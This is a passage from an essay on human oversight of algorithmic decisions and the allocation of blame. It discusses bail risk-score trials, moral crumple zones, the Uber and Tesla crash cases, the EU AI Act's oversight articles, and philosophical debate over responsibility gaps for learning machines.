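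Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

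In any such study, researchers cannot observe what the people given cash bail would have done if released without it. Randomisation still lets them compare a judge who sees the recommendation with one who doesn't. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so the same share of people in each would misbehave if released. Researchers can count the people who were released and did misbehave, and they know how many received cash bail. When they subtract one group's errors from the other's, the unknown share cancels out.

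Showing the judge the recommendation had some influence on the decisions but made no significant difference to how often they were mistaken. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% for the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, but according to the trial's own counts, that figure is for the cases in which the judge did not see it.)

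When the judge saw the recommendation, he or she overrode it in 162 of the 335 cases where it was for cash bail and 70 of the 613 where it was for a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the assessment automatically would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the judge made. They estimated the same for Llama 3, an open-source language model that they asked to decide from the same information. Both comparisons are less secure than the main one, because no court let an algorithm decide and the researchers could only calculate a range for each difference.

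In the laboratory, people who were better than the AI usually gained from its advice. In Dane County, the judge was better than the score at avoiding unnecessary cash bail, but seeing the score did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found hints that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex.

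Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few scores, so it may not apply to a junior official who has to decide many cases quickly.

### What people know that the algorithm doesn't

To be right in more than half of their overrides, a person usually needs to know something the algorithm does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what reaches a judge into recorded facts, which the algorithm also has; relevant facts missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo; and noise, such as the judge's own tiredness. A judge can do better than the algorithm by using the missing facts well, or worse by responding to the noise.

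Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 judges who received an algorithm's recommendations when deciding whether to release people before trial. Some of the judges outperformed the recommendations. The researchers found from case reports that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups had extra information, but only the judges who outperformed the algorithm used it well. With so few judges, the finding is suggestive at best.

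Another study of American bail decisions, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), is less favorable to judges. The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it reduced crime more than the judges themselves did. The model could reproduce the judges' general habits but not their reactions to individual defendants on a given day, so those reactions seem to have done more harm than good on average.

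A human may be able to help with unusual cases, because an algorithm applies the same rule to circumstances its designers never considered. A loan officer can see that an applicant's income fell last year because she was on parental leave, even if the model has no field for it. But a case can be unfamiliar to the person too. *Confirmation bias* mentions a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that used cases unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. Unusual cases may also never reach a human. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists as a flawed assumption the belief that systems will hand over to people in atypical situations.

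Staff may do better at noticing when the algorithm has gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use an algorithm's score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

Hearing the person affected is another way to get information that the model lacks. The applicant at 15% can tell the bank that she starts a better-paid job next month, and the bank can check by calling the employer. The officer also notices her voice and manner, which may be noise. The Dane County trial does not show how much a hearing adds, since the judge held one whether or not the recommendation was available.

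These examples suggest giving people and algorithms different parts of a decision. The bank's model could estimate the risk while the officer checks the facts it used and looks for any it missed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with such a planned division, too few to show a reliable gain. Their 2026 analysis linked dividing the work to better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or algorithm did better alone. That link may reflect other features of the experiments, so researchers still need to test it directly.

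### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the discretion of the person deciding, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight.

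His first objection is that the evidence suggests people mostly can't oversee algorithms well. Reviewers miss errors and override good advice, and they don't get better at judging the advice just because they are allowed to disagree with it. He adds that the job is hard by design, because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to control its quality. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

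The second objection is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Adding a human eases concern about an error-prone algorithm, so an agency can adopt it even if it could not defend letting the algorithm decide alone. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when criticised. Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it, a problem discussed in the next section.

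Green finds the same weakness in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if the court did not trust COMPAS to do that, it should have kept it out of the courtroom.

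Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. If a system is acceptable only because staff will override it constantly, he thinks the agency should improve it or drop it.

The argument about legitimacy is stronger than the claim about human ability. Green says that American judges typically override scores in harmful ways, often by detaining people who would be released under the score. In Dane County, however, most overrides were more lenient than the score, and the judge's decisions imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than the score's recommendations would have. Human review evidently works in some places, but this still supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency cannot know in advance whether its staff will resemble the Dane County judge or the students in Zurich.

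### Dignity, contestability and appeal

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy, and Green himself sets out much of this case. Many people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and some philosophers hold that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Human review can also protect due process by letting people learn about a decision, inspect the reasons for it and challenge it. A person who loses her benefits may want someone to listen and give her reasons even if the decision was correct, and a study of error rates can't show that she is wrong to want this.

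The reply works only if the review gives people these things. A doctor who signs off on a refused claim in 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, shows the patient no more respect than a program would. The reply supports only giving people a chance to put their case to someone who can change the result. It doesn't justify having a reviewer check every score before it takes effect, since the person affected never meets that reviewer or hears her reasons. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision.

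Overrides are also more likely to be correct when they follow an appeal. A reviewer who looks at every case has to find the mistakes herself, but people who appeal have often spotted a mistake or have new information. Suppose the algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, and ten people appeal, six of whom received a wrong decision. A reviewer who granted all ten appeals without reading them would raise accuracy to 82%, and one who investigated and granted only the six justified appeals would raise it to 86%. This works as long as people with good cases are more likely to appeal, which might stop being true if people learned that every appeal succeeds.

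Green answers that appeals come too late and reach too few people. They put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or lack the means to do so, and a remedy may take months. Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction, because people rarely complain about getting a loan they should have been refused. A bank or agency that relies on appeals still has to look for errors among people who don't appeal, for instance by checking a random sample of its refusals and approvals.

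## Who is blamed when an advised or supervising human gets it wrong

A bank's system recommends refusing a loan, and the loan officer agrees. It later turns out that the system had counted another person's debts. The officer is the obvious person to blame, because she could have rejected the recommendation.

### The person with the last word

On the standard view, whoever makes the final decision is responsible for it, and there are good reasons for this. The officer was the last person who could have prevented the mistake and, unlike the developers, she had the applicant's file in front of her. The rule is easy to apply, since the bank's records show who clicked "refuse". Being responsible gives the officer a reason to check the file, which she might skip if a software company took the blame for every error. The rule also means that someone owes the applicant an explanation.

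Most of these reasons assume that the officer could realistically have caught the mistake. If the bank gives her thirty seconds per file and a screen that shows only the word "refuse", she is still the last person to act, but she has little chance of noticing the wrong debts. Blaming her won't make the next officer more careful, because nobody can check a file in thirty seconds.

### Moral crumple zones

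In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whether or not anyone intended this.

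One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at that altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the plane. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had decided what the panel would show and what the pilots would practise.

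Office workers can be in the same position. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators at social media companies. Software decides which posts they see and which it removes without asking them, and the company tells them which boxes to tick. Clyde argues that such reviewers are given responsibility without power, and that the executives and engineers who design the review should answer for it. His article is an opinion piece with no data on who gets blamed. Elish's cases don't show how common the pattern is either, because she chose famous accidents.

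### What fair blame requires

We can only say that the wrong person was blamed if we have some idea of who should be. The control and knowledge conditions from the first section are a starting point. In practice, they require that someone who reviews or supervises an algorithm has authority, information (including how the system tends to fail), time and skill. These requirements are much like the Dutch criteria for meaningful review.

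Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list, by Sterz and others, of what makes oversight effective: understanding the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. However, the conditions for effective oversight differ from those for fair blame. A loan officer who wants to keep immigrants from getting loans fails the condition on intentions, and this makes her more blameworthy.

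Whether a missing requirement excuses the reviewer depends partly on who caused it to be missing. The bank is responsible for a shortage of time if it allows thirty seconds per file, but the officer is responsible if she has ten minutes and spends nine of them on her phone. She may also deserve some blame if she knows that thirty seconds is too short and tells nobody, though less if the bank punishes people who complain.

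The requirements also come in degrees, and several people can fall short at once. The officer's carelessness doesn't reduce the blame of a manager who set the thirty-second limit. Moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, as the shares do when a court divides compensation.

### A judge who may consider a score but not rely on it

In the Loomis case, mentioned in the last section, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of his COMPAS risk score in sentencing. It reasoned that the score was not "determinative" because the sentencing judge had also pointed to independent factors in deciding that Loomis could not safely be supervised in the community.

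The court set conditions for future cases. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, officials must warn judges that the formula is proprietary, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised doubts about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk. Judges may use the score to decide on diversion programmes and the terms of probation, but not to make a sentence longer or shorter. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the main opinion, explained that the score compares a defendant with people with similar records and does not predict what that defendant will do.

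A sentencing judge has full authority, training and usually enough time, but limited information. The judge learns from the warnings that a score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this defendant. In a concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the chief justice added that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. An observer would find it hard to tell which a judge had done, and perhaps the judge would too. A judge who was leaning towards probation and changes course after seeing a high score can usually find other reasons in the file. The law professor Christopher Slobogin said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score makes a defendant much less likely to avoid prison.

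Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to give a meaningful explanation of their reasoning on the record whenever they consider such a score. A higher court could then check those reasons, which would make the judge answerable but not liable, because American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. The Loomis case therefore isn't a typical crumple zone. The judge's discretion protected the tool from the legal challenge, but nobody punished the judge, and any harm from a misleading score fell on Loomis himself.

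### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents for the federal government, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

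The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention, although cameras in the cars made this possible. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

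In 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

By the four requirements, Vasquez deserved some blame. She had a brake pedal, a view of the road and enough time to react, and her whole job was to watch the road. But Uber knew, or should have known, that people struggle to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and it removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because the person who took the blame had done something wrong. Uber took none of the blame, at least in criminal law. A criminal court judges only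 the defendants whom prosecutors charge, so it cannot assign 60% of the fault to a company that was never charged.

### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury in Florida could divide the fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers within the lane and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

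On the standard view, McGee is to blame. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph the system allowed on that type of road. He told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later accepted that reacting to stop signs had been his job, not the car's. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds before the crash, he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it.

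Tesla's part in the crash began earlier. The owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, put the car in Park and then back in Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On the day of the crash the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not warn him about them or brake. Tesla had also once aired a commercial which said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". This fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, though there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial.

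In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, and Tesla owes 33% of that sum, about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Because these are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct, Tesla owes them in full, which brings its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

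Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched drivers' attention with a camera, and made the car brake for objects outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all of these features, and that none would have stopped for a driver whose foot was on the accelerator. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so verdicts like this one would discourage manufacturers from adding such features.

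Tesla's best argument is about causation, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. The argument that nobody can design for reckless drivers is weaker, at least for McGee, because Tesla's system had detected his inattention 23 times. A manufacturer with this information can do something about the driver's next trip, so Tesla was better able than an ordinary carmaker to address his inattention.

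Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict in November 2026, Curley writes, so the award isn't final.

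### How overseers and onlookers assign blame

One argument for human oversight is that people who feel responsible will take care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling changes when software narrows a person's choices. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI left all six actions available. For others, it greyed out unsafe ones so that only four, two or one remained. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

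Afterwards participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Ratings did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six actions to choose from. Only the group with a single action made significantly better decisions, so the restriction improved safety only when it removed the overseer's choice entirely, which also reduced the overseer's sense of responsibility.

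The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible they held the AI system itself, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against offering pseudo-choices. Their last round suggests that this danger is real, because people who could pick between two useless actions felt about as responsible for an unavoidable crash as people who could pick among six. The sense of responsibility seems to depend on having a choice, even when the choice can't change anything. A company could therefore make its reviewers feel responsible without giving them any real control. However, the groups with more actions had also made more mistakes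 in earlier rounds, which may have affected their answers. The participants were not trained drone operators and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently.

Onlookers seem to lean towards blaming the human too. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars. The Florida jury also gave the driver the larger share of the blame, but it assigned 33% to the manufacturer and imposed $200 million in punitive damages.

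### Whom the EU AI Act burdens

The European Union's AI Act places its oversight duties on organisations rather than on the individual reviewer. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

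In the case of the wrong debts, a regulator would therefore ask what the developer let the officer see and whom the bank had put in the job. The two articles cover authority, information and skill, but neither specifies how much time a reviewer must have. A bank that trains its officers well but gives them thirty seconds per file could claim to have followed the wording, though a regulator might reply that such oversight isn't effective or that the required support includes enough time. More broadly, Chiodo and colleagues think Article 14 oversimplifies human oversight because it doesn't distinguish between a person who can only stop a system and one who works through the decision with it.

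The Act also leaves other law in place. The bank could still discipline the officer, and national law still decides whether an injured person can sue her, the bank or the developer. The two articles were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

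### When the individual deserves the blame

Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the usual dose of a common drug, a doctor signs the prescription without reading it, and the patient is injured. The doctor had the authority to change the dose and the training to see that it was wrong, and checking it would have taken a few seconds. The injury is her fault, just as it would be if a junior colleague had written the wrong number. The developer may also be at fault for software that can produce such a dose without a warning, but this doesn't excuse the doctor.

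How much the doctor is to blame depends on how hard the error was to catch. A competent doctor could easily miss it if the recommended dose is only 20% too high and depends on a kidney measurement that the software misread. If the software shows her two hundred warnings a day and nearly all of them are pointless, the hospital has taught her to click through them. She is then less to blame for dismissing the one that mattered, and whoever left the warnings in that state is more to blame. The fault lies mainly with her if most competent doctors, with the same screen and workload, would have caught the error. If most would have missed it, replacing her won't make later patients safer.

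In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice. When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar advantage. If real juries judge the same way, doctors who fear a lawsuit have good reason to follow standard advice but gain little legal protection from rejecting unusual advice, even though that is the advice patients most need them to check.

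## Whether learning machines leave no one responsible

A doctor who signs a prescription for ten times the usual dose is to blame because she could easily have caught the mistake. But some machines change their own behaviour as they run, and perhaps nobody can foresee or catch their mistakes. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when such a machine does harm, there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible. His title has become the usual name for this supposed situation.

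One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times short. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and this costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thought that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do, and that blaming the commander would be unfair because the commander did not choose the target. He also saw no use in blaming the weapon, since it cannot suffer and so punishing it makes no sense.

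Together, the two philosophers' reasoning comes to this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about what might happen.
2. No human controls or can predict the particular outputs of a learning machine.
3. The machine is not a responsible agent.
4. So for some of the harms that learning machines cause, no one is to blame.

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws.

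The conclusion alone is modest, because many harms are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost. Learning machines are more troubling if they take over decisions that we could previously blame someone for, such as those a loan officer makes.

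### What nobody can predict

Matthias supports premise 2 with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes out every instruction can inspect the program and find the faulty line. In a neural network, what the system learns is spread over a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to test the network to infer what it has learned. If the system keeps learning while in use, it may have changed since the last test. And because it learns by trial and error, its designers must allow it to make some errors.

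Even if all this is true, the designers may still control much of what the system does. The manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the system had learned. This would not have made the lifts' movements much easier to predict, but the executive would have reached his meeting. Developers can also stop the learning before they release a system, test the fixed version, and test again before each update. A bank that retrains its credit model once a year can do this, so premise 2 is weaker for the bank's model than for the lifts.

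People can also predict how often errors will occur across many cases when they can't predict the outcome of one. Suppose tests show that a model refuses 2 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid. If 10,000 such people apply, the bank can expect about 200 wrong refusals, although it can't name those people in advance. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about most lifts is no guarantee against errors. But people rarely have guarantees about what they do. The bank knows enough to decide whether 200 wrong refusals are acceptable and to offer an appeal.

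### Blame for taking a risk

Premise 2 is about particular outputs, so the argument works only if blame requires control and knowledge of particular outputs. We don't require this when we blame people in ordinary life. Hart's drunken sea captain, from the first section, could not have known which night he would lose his ship, but he was to blame because he should have known that a drunk captain endangers his passengers. Similarly, someone who releases a machine can be to blame if she knows what kind of harm it might do, even if she doesn't know when it will happen or to whom.

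Matthias concedes part of this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point", presumably because it concerns the sale and not the half-hour wait. Someone can be responsible for creating a risk without being responsible for its result. If two banks recklessly release the same untested model and only one wrongs anybody, philosophers disagree about whether that bank deserves more blame, a question they call the problem of moral luck. Either way, the people harmed can at least blame the bank for exposing them to the risk.

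Matthias's better reply is that taking a risk isn't always wrong. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. They foresaw that some healthy people would get a frightening diagnosis, but they may have been right to accept this if the alternative was no diagnosis at all. If they were right, nobody is to blame for the false alarms.

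But whether anyone is to blame then depends on whether the designers' choice was justified, and we can ask them to justify it. They traded one kind of error against another, as the bank did when it put the loss from a default at 8,000. They or a health service also chose to use the program. Matthias thinks that society has no acceptable alternative to learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, but it is harder to believe of lifts, which can run on fixed rules if people will put up with longer waits. By contrast, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should put off using a high-risk system if they can't yet oversee it effectively.

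### Machines and organisations as agents

Few philosophers think that today's machines are responsible agents. The philosopher Christian List has compared AI systems with organisations to ask whether this must always be so. A company can have goals and make decisions that are not simply those of any one employee. List thinks an organisation can be responsible for what it does if it can judge what it ought to do, has access to the relevant information and controls its own actions. An AI system could in principle meet the same conditions.

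Companies are a difficulty for Sparrow's view because we punish them even though, like machines, they can't suffer. He could answer that a fine hurts a company's shareholders, whereas a machine has no shareholders and no money to lose. There is also a practical reason to be wary of blaming machines, which is that a bank would gladly tell a rejected applicant that the model was at fault.

List's comparison is more useful for what it implies about organisations. Suppose a bank's engineers know that its model does badly with self-employed people, and its marketing team knows that a new campaign will attract thousands of them. Neither team knows both facts, so neither can foresee the many wrong refusals that follow. The bank as a whole had both facts and could have put them together. If the bank is an agent, it may be to blame even though no employee is, and the argument for a responsibility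 gap fails in this case. Sceptics about group agents would also find someone to blame, namely the managers who should have made the two teams talk to each other.

### Many hands

The two teams are an example of the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an avoidable harm, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in the 1990s. Any program that a large team writes can raise the problem, whether or not it uses machine learning. Nissenbaum also warned against treating bugs as inevitable, because then nobody asks who let them through. Her warning applies to Matthias, who regards errors as a normal part of how learning systems work.

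The article on the Blog of the APA points out that each person's contribution may be so diffuse that it is hard to hold anyone more than a small percentage responsible. But shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%, and Baum and colleagues think the same is true of answerability. A system's developer and its user can each owe a full account of the same harm, so an explanation from the bank's engineers doesn't excuse its marketing team from giving one.

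The main difficulty is often that outsiders can't find out who knew what. An organisation can help by recording who approved the data, who set the threshold and who read the test results. Nissenbaum proposed holding software developers strictly liable for the harm their products do, so that victims would get compensation even if they never learned who was at fault.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

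The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In his view, holding people responsible can mean demanding explanations from them, criticising them or correcting them, as well as blaming them. We can respond in all these ways to the people who build and use a machine, and he thinks we can even respond in some of them to the machine. If a bank's model wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can demand reasons from the bank and insist that it fix the model, even if no one there deserves blame.

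Matthias could accept all this and reply that there is still no one to blame, so the two partly disagree about what "responsibility" covers. The applicant's right to demand reasons also doesn't ensure that anyone at the bank can give them.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci make the dispute easier to follow by distinguishing four gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when no one deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
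- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved in a decision can't explain it to those it affects. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" is in this position.
- A public accountability gap exists when officials can't account to the public for what a system does, such as a minister who can't tell parliament how software picks benefit claimants for fraud checks.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or run a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, the engineers may assume that the bank will check for unfair refusals while the bank assumes that they already have.

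Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Strict liability could compensate every applicant the model wrongly refused, even if nobody could tell them why. A clear explanation might show that nobody was to blame. An active responsibility gap can exist for years before anyone is harmed.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that we should tolerate some gaps in responsibility and even welcome them. Some choices are tragic because whatever a person does, she fails someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may suffer for years over her choice, and others may blame her although she did nothing wrong. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her the suffering and the blame.

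But the machine needs a rule for choosing between the patients, and somebody has to approve it. If a hospital board approves it, the burden moves from the doctor at the bedside to people who can think about the question calmly and defend their answer in public. This may well be an improvement, but the board is then answerable for the rule. Danaher's argument also applies only to tragic choices, so it does not cover mistakes such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

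### Tracking and tracing

Another response to the argument is to design systems so that premise 2 is less of a problem. As Baum and colleagues explain, Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

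Neither condition requires anyone to watch every decision. If the bank's executives decide that a default costs 4,000 instead of 8,000, a system that tracks their reasons will start approving applicants with a 15% risk. If the head of credit risk understands how the model goes wrong and can take it out of use, the system also meets the tracing condition. A system in which an officer clicks "approve" or "refuse" on every file may fail both conditions if nobody at the bank understands the model.

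It is harder to say which reasons a system should track. Baum and colleagues borrow Mecacci's example of a self-driving car that may brake correctly for every pedestrian and still fail to respond to the driver's wider plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In their own example, a software agent handles email for a woman who leads a research group. Each of its decisions to decline a meeting looks reasonable, but over several weeks they cut one of her students off from supervision. Baum and colleagues suggest that she write down her purposes and limits in advance, look for patterns in what the agent has done, and revise her instructions. They admit that this paperwork could create an illusion of control if nobody takes it seriously.

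Meeting the conditions makes it much easier to say who is responsible, but it doesn't make a system good, since the system could perfectly track the reasons of a prejudiced manager. If a company releases a system that nobody understands, people can blame the company for releasing it, even if they can't blame anyone for the particular output that did the harm.

### Three kinds of harm

The strength of the argument for a gap depends on what people knew, or should have known, before the harm. If the bank knows that its system sometimes mixes up the debts of people with the same name and leaves it running, the argument fails. The manager who could have had it fixed had both knowledge and control, so she is responsible even though she couldn't predict which applicant would suffer.

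Sometimes the bank knows of no defect but can foresee a type of harm. Anyone who retrains credit models should know that an update can make a model unfair to some group of applicants. Suppose an update has this effect on seasonal workers. If the bank never compared refusal rates between groups, it was negligent and deserves blame. If it made sensible checks and still missed the problem, there may be nobody to blame. The argument is then right about culpability, but the bank still owes the seasonal workers an explanation, and it may owe them money.

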